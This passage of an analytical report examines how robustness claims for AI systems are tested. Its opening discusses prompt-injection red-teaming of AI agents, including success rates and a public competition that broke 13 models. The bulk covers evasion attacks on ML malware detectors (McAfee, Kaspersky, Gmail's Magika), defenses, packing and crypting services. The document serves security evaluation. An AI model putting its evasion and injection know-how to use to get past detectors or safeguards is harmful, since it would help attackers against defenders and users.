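Those figures also show that the simple formula can be badly wrong. GPT-5.5 had the lowest initial rate, 0.49%, which implies a 27% chance of at least one success in 64 independent tries, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 65% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's initial rate of 2.05% implies a 73% chance, but the attacker succeeded on 31%. The fixed test therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order for resistance to the adaptive attacker.

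The upper bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Kaur argues that a system may fail on a kind of input that is common in use but almost never appears in the test, so a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption linking the test inputs to those in use. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which would normally suggest a success rate below 1.5%. But when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

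The result also depends on who does the testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change the result. A large and varied group of attackers helps expose weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke all 13, though the success rate against the most resistant was 0.5%. At that rate, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 22% of the time.

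### What a retraining gain shows

When a vendor retrains a detector on altered files and the detection rate rises, the detector has learned something about those alterations. Neither McAfee nor Unit 42 reported running the same attack again after retraining, and even that would not show how well the detector performs against a different attack.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested two attacks on a Windows malware detector designed for regular updating. The first changed the detector's input features directly, with full knowledge of the model, and succeeded every time against the original detector. The second altered real program files, guided only by the detector's scores, and succeeded 13% of the time. Retraining the detector against each attack cut that attack's success rate to as little as 3.2% for the first and 5.1% for the second.

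When the attacks were swapped, detectors trained against the first had no protection against the second, and detectors trained against the second remained fully vulnerable to the first. A vendor that published only the results for the attack each detector was trained against could have reported two impressive improvements, and readers could easily have mistaken either one for general resistance.

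The two attacks were very different, so this is a hard test of whether resistance carries over. Retraining may do better with more varied examples. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes 15 rounds of retraining for Android malware detectors, each with a newly trained attacker. The aim was to show the detectors many versions of each malicious app so that they would not learn to resist just one strategy. The researchers also tested the retrained detectors against attackers and alterations left out of the training, which vendors could readily do too.

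New attacks may succeed even after a model is retrained. Evtimov and colleagues describe repeated retraining as a game of whack-a-mole, and note that attackers who knew how a defense worked have consistently beaten defenses that scored high on standard tests.

More retraining isn't always better. In Li and colleagues' study, more extensive retraining lowered the second attack's success rate from 5.1% to 3.2%, but detection of ordinary malware fell by 32% to 44%.

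### From one model to a whole product

Suppose an attack gets 10% of malicious files past a static model, and the product's behavior monitoring also misses 10% of all the malicious files. If the misses are unrelated, only 1% of the files will get past both layers. If both layers miss the same files, 10% will. A test of either layer alone can't show which is the case, however many files it uses.

Anthropic says the two main safeguards in its browser test fail independently, because one checks what the model reads and the other checks what it tries to do. The clean result with both switched on is consistent with that claim, but confirming it would require counts of what each safeguard missed alone. Adding a safeguard also doesn't always bring a visible benefit. In the coding test, attacks on another model, Claude Mythos 5, succeeded in eight of 40 scenarios without the added safeguard and in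 11 with it, though the difference may well be due to chance.

A weak component can also make the whole product vulnerable. Gmail's malware detection uses one model to decide which specialized classifiers should examine a file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how researchers attacked this kind of routing model and used the results to fool Google's production classifier. The routing model's developers had never presented it as resistant to attack. Because it did not judge whether files were malicious, testing only the malware classifiers could have missed the problem.

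Conversely, a vulnerable model may pose little risk in practice. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and argue that companies can often reduce it more cheaply by changing the system around the model. In one of their examples, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its decisions involve an attack. Even if hardening stopped every attack, it would be worthwhile only if it reduced accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This assumes that an attack does no more damage than an ordinary mistake. A single missed ransomware file can do far more damage, which may justify a larger loss of accuracy.

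## How much depends on what the test assumes the attacker knows?

McAfee's network did far worse against attackers who knew more about it. Kaspersky in 2021 and Google in 2025 also varied what the attacker knew in their self-tests, and their results at first seem to conflict. In Kaspersky's test, an attacker who couldn't see the model did about as well as one who could. In Google's, hiding the model cut the attacker's success rate from over 90% to 35%.

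### Kaspersky's stand-in network

Kaspersky's researchers set out to attack the company's product models, but they tested a stand-in they call "similar to our product model". It was a static detector for Windows programs, trained on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. The researchers don't explain how it differed from the actual product model.

Secondhand accounts obscure this, as they do with Palo Alto Networks' stand-in. AVID's *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* (2023) and PromptRiskDB's entry of the same title, both based on MITRE ATLAS's account, describe an attack on one of Kaspersky's own antimalware models. The company's popular article *Artificial intelligence* is just as imprecise, saying that the team attacked "their own malware detection model".

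Unlike most of the other vendors, the researchers published their false positive rate. They set the threshold to allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, and at that setting the network detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection.

With full knowledge of the network, the researchers removed about 89% of its detections. The network had detected only 60% of malware before the attack, so it would now detect about 7%. Changing one group of features removed 80% of detections and changing another removed 73%, so protecting either group alone would not have been enough.

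They also looked for a single addition that would make any malicious file look harmless. This would be especially dangerous because one skilled person could create it and many others could reuse it. Their best attempt removed only 17% of detections, and a small set of additions, each meant for a different group of files, removed 25% to 30%. They concluded that no universal addition existed for this version of the network. That conclusion is too strong, because they describe their method as naive and a better search might have found one.

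The next test, a gray-box one, assumed that the model runs on the company's servers, while software on the customer's machine extracts each file's features and sends them to the model. An attacker can't see the model, but can reverse-engineer the software to learn the features and can scan any file to get a verdict. The researchers trained substitute networks with different designs on files that the original model had never seen. A transfer attack prepared on these substitutes worked about as well as the white-box attack, though it took more computation.

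In some cases the transfer attack even did better than the white-box attack, which surprised the researchers. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, describes the usual expectation that evasion gets easier as the attacker learns more. In principle, the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best gray-box one, because an attacker who has the full model can still build a substitute and attack that instead. Kaspersky's white-box attack was therefore not the strongest possible, and a more capable attacker might remove more than 89% of detections.

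The choice of attack matters in transfer tests too. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on a small neural network and tried them on a different type of model trained on public malware data. A simple one-step attack succeeded up to 52.9% of the time and beat a more elaborate ten-step attack at every setting. Those rates include the files that the target misjudged even without an attack, about 12% of the total. A vendor that had tried only the ten-step attack would have reported a peak of 45.2%, making the target look more resistant than it was.

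### What Kaspersky's result leaves out

Kaspersky's researchers, like McAfee's, changed lists of features. They allowed only additions and kept the numbers consistent with one another, so that each list could plausibly match a real file. They expected most such files to run normally, but they don't report building or running any. Their statement that it is "easy to change files" to avoid detection is therefore stronger than their evidence.

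The researchers did not test the black-box case, where the customer's machine sends whole files to the company, so an attacker learns nothing about the features. They considered this the hardest system to attack, but said that legal restrictions and the volume of traffic usually prevent a vendor from collecting every file.

Several published defenses failed. Training a second network on the first one's scores didn't help, and neither did adding random noise to the training data. Another method looks for files whose scores vary unusually when parts of the network are randomly switched off. It caught half of the altered samples but also flagged about 10% of unaltered malware as altered. The researchers give no figure for harmless files. If the method flagged those at the same rate, it would produce 10,000 times as many false alarms as their threshold allowed.

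They also describe a defense that doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, a monotonic network, whose score can never fall when a feature's value rises. If x′ is at least as large as x in every feature, then h(x′) ≥ h(x). If a malicious file scores above the threshold, even an attacker who knows every weight in the network can't bring it below the threshold by adding content, provided that the additions don't lower any feature.

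But the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who packs the program or rewrites parts of it, since that can lower the values of some features. A monotonic network also can't treat any feature as a sign that a file is harmless, which may make it less accurate. Kaspersky's article gives no test results for this defense.

Kaspersky adds that confusing one model "will not, by itself, lead to misclassification of malware" by its products, which have other layers. The Bad Rabbit case makes this plausible, but the researchers do not report testing altered malware against the full product. If their altered samples existed only as lists of numbers, the product could not have scanned them.

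### Gmail's public model

Google's researchers attacked the routing model that Gmail was using, a small neural network called Magika that identifies a file's type. Gmail ran the same weights that Google had released to the public. The model's developers acknowledged in *Magika* (2024) that attackers might use the public model to work out how to fool it.

Several of those developers then tried it with colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes how the team sent a few files through Gmail to check that it behaved like the public version. An outsider could have done the same, so a white-box test was realistic here.

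The test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types that Magika recognized. They came from the model's ordinary test data, so an attack succeeded if Magika misidentified the file's type, whether or not the file was malicious. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of any file, which helps explain why very small changes could fool it.

When the altered files didn't have to remain valid, changing five bytes fooled the model about 90% of the time. When the researchers required valid files and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, reaching 90% took 13 bytes, and with more changes the attack succeeded every time. The 13-byte figure is more realistic but covers only seven of the 113 file types. The researchers checked that the malware still worked for the files in their Gmail demonstration, but not across all the formats.

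Next, they considered what would happen if Gmail switched to a retrained copy of Magika with private weights. An attacker would then have to train a substitute from the public design and similar data. With one substitute and ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, while changing ten bytes had fooled the public model on nearly every file.

The 35% figure therefore applies to an attacker with a single substitute. As the researchers trained more substitutes and attacked them together, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack. Training the original Magika took just under seven days on one computer with a single graphics card, so a small group could probably train several substitutes.

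### One PDF through Gmail

These figures describe Magika alone. For the product test, the team sent one malicious PDF through Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission, and it reached a second account under the researchers' control. This proves that the whole system could fail, but only under particular conditions:

- Popular antivirus scanners already missed the PDF. The researchers chose it for that reason, so that Gmail wouldn't recognize it by its signature.
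- They removed the ".pdf" extension from the file's name. With the extension in place, Gmail appeared to send the file straight to its PDF scanner, whatever Magika made of it.
- They also altered the file to fool older file-type tools, because Magika was not Gmail's only check.
- The recipient's computer had to open a file with no extension. Ubuntu 22, a version of the Linux operating system, did so, but on other systems an attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

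The researchers state that Gmail would normally send such a file to the right scanner and detect it. However, in describing the demonstration, they don't report whether Gmail detected the same PDF, also without its extension, with its contents unchanged. That comparison matters because other scanners had already missed the file, and Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too.

### Defending Gmail with a secret

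Google's researchers looked for a private version of Magika that would resist attacks prepared on the public one. One idea was to hide which parts of each file the model reads. This greatly reduced the success rate of an attacker with one substitute, but the rate rose above 90% again with up to 4,096 substitutes.

Adversarial training worked against small changes, but nearly every attack succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. Training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Gmail's scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week, so even a small loss of accuracy would affect many of them.

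The chosen defense scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. The attacker knew the method but not the key, and trained 512 substitute models with other keys. After changing 50 bytes, this attacker succeeded only 20% of the time. The earlier 35% success rate came from an attacker who had one substitute model and changed ten bytes, so the defense helped more than a comparison of the two percentages suggests. It added less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed it in Gmail.

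Fifty bytes is not much of an obstacle, though. The researchers point out that a malware author can change 1,000 bytes if the program still works, and that the number of changed bytes doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort. They used that number partly because it makes defenses easier to compare. Even random changes could fool the defended model if there were many more of them.

The 20% applies only to transfer attacks. The researchers accept that a long enough query attack, in which the attacker sends files to the deployed system and learns from its responses, could get around the defense. They also don't claim to stop attacks prepared on unrelated models, or an attacker with full access to the private model.

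They also don't report repeating the Gmail demonstration after the change. In one place they call their earlier attacks "unlikely to remain effective", and in another they say that none of them still work. The first statement fits the published evidence better.

Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) later introduced a new public model that recognizes more than 200 file types, but did not mention resistance to attack. The project page for Google's *Magika* says it still routes files for Gmail. Outsiders can't tell whether Gmail's current version uses the secret key or whether the 20% figure still applies.

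### Why the results seem to conflict

Google's 35% came from an attacker who had one substitute model and could change only ten bytes. Kaspersky let its attacker add more and use more computation. When Google's researchers gave their attacker more substitutes, hiding the weights made much less difference in their test too, which suggests that private weights mainly increased the resources an attacker needed.

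The attacker's knowledge of the model's input may matter more. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) divide an attacker's position into four parts: the features they know, the learning algorithm they use, the training data they have, and the features they can change. They note that security companies often protect their models by keeping the features secret rather than the algorithm. Kaspersky's gray-box attacker knew the original network's features but not its design or training data, and did about as well as an attacker who knew everything.

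| Test | Attacker has the full model | Attacker has substitutes and knows how the model reads its input | Attacker has substitutes but doesn't know exactly how the model reads its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2019 | Detection fell to 9.9% | Detection fell to 14.7% | Detection fell to 69.5% |
| Kaspersky, 2021 | 89% of detections removed | About the same, with more computation | Not tested |
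| Google, 2025: original design | About 90% success with 5 bytes | 35% with 10 bytes and one substitute; much higher with many | Not applicable |
| Google, 2025: hidden choice of bytes | Not reported | Not applicable | Above 90% with enough substitutes |
| Google, 2025: secret key | Could succeed; no rate given | Not applicable | 20% with 50 bytes and 512 substitutes |

The rows measure different things, so the percentages are comparable only within a test. In McAfee's test, not knowing how the network turned system calls into numbers hurt the attacker far more than not having the network itself. Google's secret key worked similarly, by hiding the form in which the model reads a file. But hiding the choice of bytes failed against an attacker with enough substitutes, and McAfee's 69.5% might also have fallen if its researchers had given the attacker more substitutes.

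### Matching the test to the product

A vendor should assume that the attacker knows at least what its method of distributing the product reveals. If the model ships in software that runs on customers' machines, an attacker can get a copy and take it apart, as outsiders did with Cylance's antivirus product. Any claim about such a model needs a white-box test.

Moving the model to the vendor's servers hides its weights but not necessarily its features. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky white paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, recommended this move as a defense against white-box attacks. Its example was an Android detector that collects an app's features on the phone and sends them to a model in the cloud. Two years later, Kaspersky's gray-box test assumed the same arrangement for Windows programs, and the attack worked about as well as one on a fully exposed model. A vendor that relies on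 this arrangement should therefore tell its testers what the features are and let them request verdicts.

An email service receives the whole attachment, so outsiders need not learn anything about the features. Gmail would have been a black-box case if Google had not published the model. But anyone can open two email accounts and see which attachments get through, much as Google's researchers did. A realistic black-box test should therefore let the attacker send many files and adapt to the results, which Google's test of the secret key did not allow.

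Chistyakov and Andreev argued that repeated guessing against a cloud model would take a long time and be "easily detected". That depends on the vendor seeing the guesses. If the product can scan files offline, an attacker can test as many guesses as they like in private.

### When the secret gets out

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that defenders should assume the attacker knows how a defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, provided it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A model that withstands attackers with full knowledge will also withstand those with less, but the reverse isn't true.

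Google's defense follows the principle, because the researchers published the method and assumed that only the key and the private model would stay secret. But the key is harder to replace, because the private model is trained on files scrambled with one particular key, and a new key requires a newly trained model. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes the same requirement for a similar defense in image recognition. If training took about as long as it did for the original Magika, Google would need around a week to replace a leaked key after noticing the leak.

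Whether an attacker could extract the key is unknown. When Google's researchers hid only the choice of bytes, an attacker could narrow it down by querying the deployed model, which saved computation. The researchers don't report trying to recover the key this way. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) notes that carefully designed attacks could bypass an earlier key-based defense for images. Google's defense may be stronger, but this is a good reason to test it against an attacker who can send queries.

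An attacker may not need a leak. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) warned that copying a model from its answers could be a step toward evading it. In *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained substitutes for 11 antivirus products, ten of them commercial, using only the products' verdicts. On average, the substitutes gave the same verdict as the original product on 97.4% of test files. The researchers used only static scans and had no limit on the number of queries.

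A substitute model that usually agrees with a product doesn't always help an attacker much in evading it. Two existing attack methods, guided by these substitutes, evaded the real products only 9% and 21% of the time on average. A third attack, which used more detailed information from the same substitutes, succeeded 84% of the time.

Routine updates did little to make the substitutes obsolete. Yang and colleagues rechecked seven of the products after seven months, and average agreement had fallen only from 97.5% to 95.9%. This suggests that a vendor can't count on ordinary updates to undo what an attacker has learned. They used the same test files each time, however, so the result doesn't show how well the old substitutes would predict verdicts on new malware.

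A vendor that relies on a secret could publish separate success rates for attackers who have it and attackers who don't. Attackers without the secret succeed 20% of the time against the defended Gmail model when they change 50 bytes. Google's researchers give no rate for attackers with full access, saying only that they could still succeed.

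## Do real attackers behave like the attackers in the tests?

White-box attacks on neural networks, such as Google's attack on Magika, usually rely on gradients. Gradients are calculated from a network's internal weights and show which small changes to an input would shift its output fastest. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) asked whether criminals use them. Four of the six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence. Two had led earlier research on evasion: Hyrum Anderson led Endgame's 2017 test, and Fabio Pierazzi led the 2019 study that distinguished altered feature lists from working files. Neither had an obvious motive to play the subject down, which makes their doubts somewhat more credible.

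### Nine thousand uncertain web pages

The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from such an attack. They then obtained data from a well-known security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal information such as passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to check them. This is the phishing case that NIST describes.

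The vast majority of the pages resembled nothing in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. For example, someone who imitates a small bank missing from that data may evade the detector without trying to. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the remaining pages and found tricks that have been known for decades.

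The sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently passed. A gradient-based attack is designed to produce exactly that kind of confident mistake, so the researchers were searching where they were least likely to find one. Even if they had found such a page, it might not have shown how its maker chose the changes. They call for forensic methods that could determine this, and concede that real attackers may compute gradients. On the question in their title, their slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence shows that simple, old tricks can cause problems for a commercial detector, but not how often criminals use anything more advanced.

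Later papers have been less careful, in both directions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence that attackers use gradients. It concludes that most defenses against such attacks bring too little benefit to justify their drawbacks. It also states that real attackers have no white-box access to deployed models, which may be true of many network detectors but wasn't true of Gmail's file-type model.

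*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) uses the same phishing data to support nearly the opposite view, that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. It describes the 9,000 pages as having "evaded" the detector. But the detector was uncertain about those pages, so they went to human experts. That means extra work for the company, but the attackers didn't necessarily succeed.

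### A contest that experts won by hand

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which participants tried to get phishing pages past machine-learning models. The organizer, CUJO AI, describes the rules in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change each page's code so that a model put the probability of phishing below 0.1, while the page still looked the same in a browser. Each page earned one point for each of the seven models it fooled, so a perfect score was 70. If teams tied, the one with fewer queries won. CUJO AI's staff found that a perfect score was possible but took a few days of intense effort.

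The winning team used 320 queries, or about 4.6 for each of the 70 possible points, and the third-placed team used 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their expertise in the field. The winning team was the last to submit a solution, and the third-placed team was the first. The contest rewarded using fewer queries, but a criminal who wants a page online quickly may prefer the faster method.

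Research papers usually measure cost the way the contest did. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none accounted for human effort.

Expertise was enough in the contest, but gradients might still have helped. Contestants could also query the models directly, which many real systems don't allow. Facebook's spam detector, another of the researchers' cases, has four layers, the first of which are meant to block mass attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The final answer combines several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer may not learn which change mattered, or even that a machine-learning model was involved.

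The phishing sample could also have missed pages that evaded detection as well as the contest required. A page with a phishing probability below 0.1, the contest's standard, would probably not have appeared among the 9,000 uncertain pages, even if its maker had used only expertise.

### What packing does to a static model

Packing is the best-documented low-effort tactic in malware. In three years of data from a security vendor, Aghakhani and colleagues found that 75% of malicious files were packed, as were up to 50% of harmless ones. These are minimum figures, because detection tools miss some packed files. A model may still learn to treat packing as a sign that a file is malicious if its training data contain few packed harmless files.

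The researchers showed this by training a model on packed malware and unpacked harmless files. On similar files, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones. When they gave it packed harmless files, it flagged 23.4%. In a more extreme experiment, they used one set of packing tools for the harmless training files and another for the malicious ones, then swapped the two sets for the test. The model was right between 0.01% and 12.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, because it had learned to recognize the packing tool rather than the malware.

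A better-balanced training set helped, since most packing tools leave some useful traces of the original program. The researchers tested the model on unfamiliar tools by training it on files from eight packing tools and testing it on files from a ninth, leaving out each of the nine in turn. They also trained it on all nine and tested it on packed files that had been in circulation. In February 2019, they submitted packed files to six commercial static engines on VirusTotal.

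| Test by Aghakhani and colleagues | Harmless packed files wrongly flagged | Malicious packed files missed |
|---|---|---|
| One tool left out of training: six of the nine tools | 5% to 17% | 3% to 5% |
| One tool left out of training: the other three tools | 44% to 83% | 2% to 3% |
| Trained on nine tools, tested on files in circulation | 7% | 42% |
| Six commercial engines | 67% to 92% | 9% to 34% |

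When files were packed with a commonly available tool that the model hadn't seen before, it still caught at least 95% of the malware, and its main problem was false alarms. On files in circulation, it raised few false alarms but missed 42% of the malware. The difference may be due to malware authors often preferring customized packing to commonly available tools. The 42% isn't an estimate for any product, because a vendor would train its model on many more kinds of packing, but it shows how badly a model can do on packing it hasn't seen.

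One commercial engine caught 81.7% of the malware that the researchers had packed with a particular tool, but it also flagged 81.5% of the harmless files packed with the same tool, so its verdict was almost no help in telling whether a packed file was malicious. The other engines showed much the same pattern. In a smaller test, the researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, and more than ten antivirus engines flagged 564 of them. These results are from 2019 and concern VirusTotal's engines, not full products. Still, a vendor that tested only packed malware and published the detection rate would have hidden these false alarms.

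Attackers can also combine small changes with packing. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a model on a balanced mix of packed and unpacked files, then made small additions to 2,494 malicious files that it had detected. The model then classified 2,483 of them as benign. Its false positive rate of 9.7% was already too high for commercial use, and the researchers knew which features it used. But their explanation applies more widely. When packing hides a program's real code, a static model has to rely on what is left, and an attacker can often change that without affecting the program.

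No amount of training lets a model recover information that isn't visible in a file. When the researchers encrypted whole programs and removed the clues from file size and randomness, a model trained on such files did no better than chance.

### Why a larger study found less harm

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers collected 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 malware families, and trained a static model to tell them from harmless files. They found almost no relationship between how much a family used packing and how well the model detected that family (a correlation of 0.015), which suggests that packing did not make malware harder to detect.

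The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Dambra and colleagues tested whether known packing tools reduced the performance of a model whose training data included the same malware families. Aghakhani and colleagues had also found that a model could do fairly well under such conditions, but their model made far more errors on some kinds of packing missing from its training data.

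Dambra and colleagues could also identify only well-known packing tools, which 22% of their malicious files used. A single common tool accounted for 14% of the files. They warn that some families their model struggled with may have used custom packing that went undetected. If so, the study counted some packed malware as unpacked, which would weaken any correlation.

The correlation also concerns only how well the model caught malware. A model that treated packing as a sign of malware would easily detect heavily packed families, so the same result could occur even if it wrongly flagged many harmless packed programs.

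Another of their experiments used malware families that were missing from the training data, which is closer to what a new attack looks like. The static model was 81.5% accurate on these families and a dynamic model was 89.8% accurate, although the static model had done better on familiar families. A vendor that tests altered versions of known malware may therefore choose the wrong model for new malware.

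In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) investigated what static models rely on. They trained models on six mixtures of files from Aghakhani and colleagues' collection. All the malware was packed, and the packed share of the harmless files rose from 0% to 100% across the mixtures. They then used an explanation tool that built a small decision tree to imitate each model and ranked the features that mattered most.

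When the training data contained no packed harmless files, the models relied heavily on a trace that a common compiler leaves in unpacked programs. Adding packed harmless files made that shortcut less useful, but the models then relied on another one, traces of digital-signature certificates, which were more common in harmless files. Overall, the models were more than 90% accurate, but 85% to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behavior.

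Mohammed and Zhang did not test any commercial products. A feature can also be useful without describing behavior. For example, a valid signature gives some information about where a file came from. Their explanation tool may also oversimplify. On a second dataset, it sometimes assigned all the importance to a single feature, but the model was over 95% accurate, which seems implausible with only one feature.

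Their main finding nevertheless fits what attackers have done. Aghakhani and colleagues note that valid digital signatures helped malware such as Stuxnet and LockerGoga get past security products. A model that has learned to treat signed files as safe would be likely to miss such malware, and a self-test that makes small changes to unsigned malware would not reveal this weakness.

### Criminals test their products too

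A criminal doesn't need to know how to pack a file, because others sell the service. On May 27, 2025, police in several countries seized four websites that helped criminals hide malware. A statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, describes two services. "Crypting", which overlaps with packing, uses software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. "Counter-antivirus" services let customers check whether security products still detect a file. Investigators made undercover purchases and linked the sites to known ransomware groups.

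AVCheck was the best known of the sites. According to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, Dutch police described it as one of the largest services of its kind and called crypting an "essential step" in deploying malware. Criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. The FBI connected one of them, Cryptor.biz, to the Ryuk ransomware and at least 37 other investigations. The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, a police campaign unrelated to the security company of the same name.

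These services put the real attacker in much the same position as the black-box attacker in a vendor's test, except that the criminal may check many products, while most self-tests cover one model. A criminal could also use VirusTotal, but security researchers can download files submitted there, as Dambra and colleagues did for their study. People who run a service for criminals have a strong reason to keep their customers' files away from the vendors.

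Attackers may check a file against a vendor's product before the vendor sees any version of it. A test that counts their early failures as successes for the detector may therefore include attempts that a real customer would never face.

The seizures show that criminals paid for these services, but they don't show how well the services worked. Police and prosecutors also have some reason to emphasize the importance of the sites they close. But ten years of business would be hard to explain if customers had found the checks useless.

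The trade in criminal tools continued after that. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the same campaign took down 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to malware services. One target was StealC, a program that steals passwords.

Criminals have also hidden StealC and other malware with a packing service called Shanya, according to *Inside Shanya, a packer-as-a-service fueling modern attacks*, by the security vendor Sophos. Sophos first found advertisements for the service in late 2024 and has since seen it used in attacks involving Akira, Medusa, Qilin and Crytox ransomware. The seller promised each customer a more or less unique version. If that is true, every new customer's malware could have packing that was not in a static model's training data. Aghakhani and colleagues' model often handled such unfamiliar packing badly.

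Sophos says that some of the machines in its detection counts probably belonged to people testing the packing service. Its evidence is limited to what its products and analysts noticed, and the article advertises the company's protection. ThaiCERT's *Shanya* (2025), a warning from Thailand's computer emergency team, draws on the Sophos research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Switching the product off

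Some attackers try to disable the detector rather than fool it for long. Sophos found that ransomware groups often combined Shanya with an "EDR killer", a program that tries to shut down security software such as endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch what programs do on a computer. The one Sophos examined looked for a long list of security products, including some of Sophos's own. Sophos notes that being on the list doesn't mean a product is successfully shut down.

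Packing still matters in such an attack, because the EDR killer has to get past the product before it can do anything. After that, the detector's accuracy on the ransomware may be irrelevant, since the detector may never classify it. An evasion rate for the model doesn't account for this. Sophos says the combination of packing services and EDR killers is very popular with ransomware groups, and expects both to remain in use for the foreseeable future.

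Other attackers try to evade the sandbox. Dambra and colleagues cite measurements that 40% to 80% of modern malware uses at least one technique to avoid analysis. A program that behaves harmlessly when it detects signs of analysis can defeat a dynamic model without any change designed to fool the model. This is a problem for the usual answer to packing, which is to run the file and see what it does.

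### When a clever attack is worth the money

Apruzzese and colleagues say simple tactics are popular because criminals choose the cheapest method that works. They quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, who argued that the main expense is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognizable mark on all of them, rather than calculating the right change to a file.

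A criminal who can buy simple tools at affordable prices has little reason to hire a machine-learning specialist. The Record reports that crypting services cost $15 to $1,000, depending on how often the customer wants to test a file. The Hacker News (2025), citing research by the security company eSentire, reports that one crypting tool cost $159 for three months or $799 for life.

Someone who sells to many criminals may have a reason to develop an expensive evasion method. Suppose a method costs F to develop and v to apply to each file, and gets a fraction p of files past the detector. If attackers use it on n files, the average cost of a success is (F/n + v)/p. With a development cost of $100,000, a cost of $1 per file and a success rate of 50%, each success costs about $20,000 if attackers use the method on ten files but only $22 if they use it on 10,000. The research can therefore be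 cheap for each buyer if the method keeps working long enough.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defense which stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because most real attackers have limited knowledge. This is a fair objection to judging every defense by the worst case, as Carlini and colleagues' principle might suggest. However, an attacker who knows nothing about a model can buy a tool made by someone who has studied it closely. The argument is therefore strongest for defenses that force attackers to start again for each target, and weakest where one method works on many files.

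In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Google's researchers accept that the claim about gradients could apply to their own attack, but suggest that an attacker could make random changes and keep those that worked best. In their view, this would be much the same attack without the gradient. If so, the gradient mainly helps testers find a weakness faster, and a patient attacker could find the same weakness by guessing. Guessing would probably take more tries or larger changes, so the 13 bytes that fooled Magika 90% of the time shouldn't be taken as a measure of the effort a real attacker would need.

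A model-specific attack may even take less effort in some cases. Google had published Magika, so anyone could study it for free, without sending any files to Gmail. It is not known whether criminals did so.

There is better evidence that criminals study simpler detection methods. Aghakhani and colleagues describe how the makers of the Zeus malware kept its files from looking too random, because security tools often treat randomness as a sign of packing. The malware makers were evading a known rule rather than a learned model, and they needed no gradient. But they still worked out what a detector measures and adjusted their files to suit, much as the gray-box attackers in vendors' tests do.

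### What a test of small changes leaves unmeasured

McAfee and Kaspersky allowed only additions, and Google limited the number of changed bytes. These limits make experiments easier to control, but they exclude packing, which can transform most of a file at once.

The omission could be large. Suppose 75% of malware uses packing, as in Aghakhani and colleagues' data, and a model misses 42% of those files, as theirs did on files in circulation. The model would miss 31.5% of all malware even if it caught all unpacked malware and resisted every small change. Those two percentages don't describe any one product, but a vendor could easily measure its own. It would need to leave some packing tools out of the training data, test the model on both malicious and benign packed files, and publish the false positive rate next to the detection rate.

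A more realistic test would also give the attackers a copy of the finished product, let them check files in private for several weeks, and count only the files they chose to release. The testers could record their hours and expenses as well as their queries. A customer would learn more about the likely attackers from a result such as "two people needed three weeks" than from the number of changed bytes. The testers should also be allowed to try to disable the product, since ransomware groups do.

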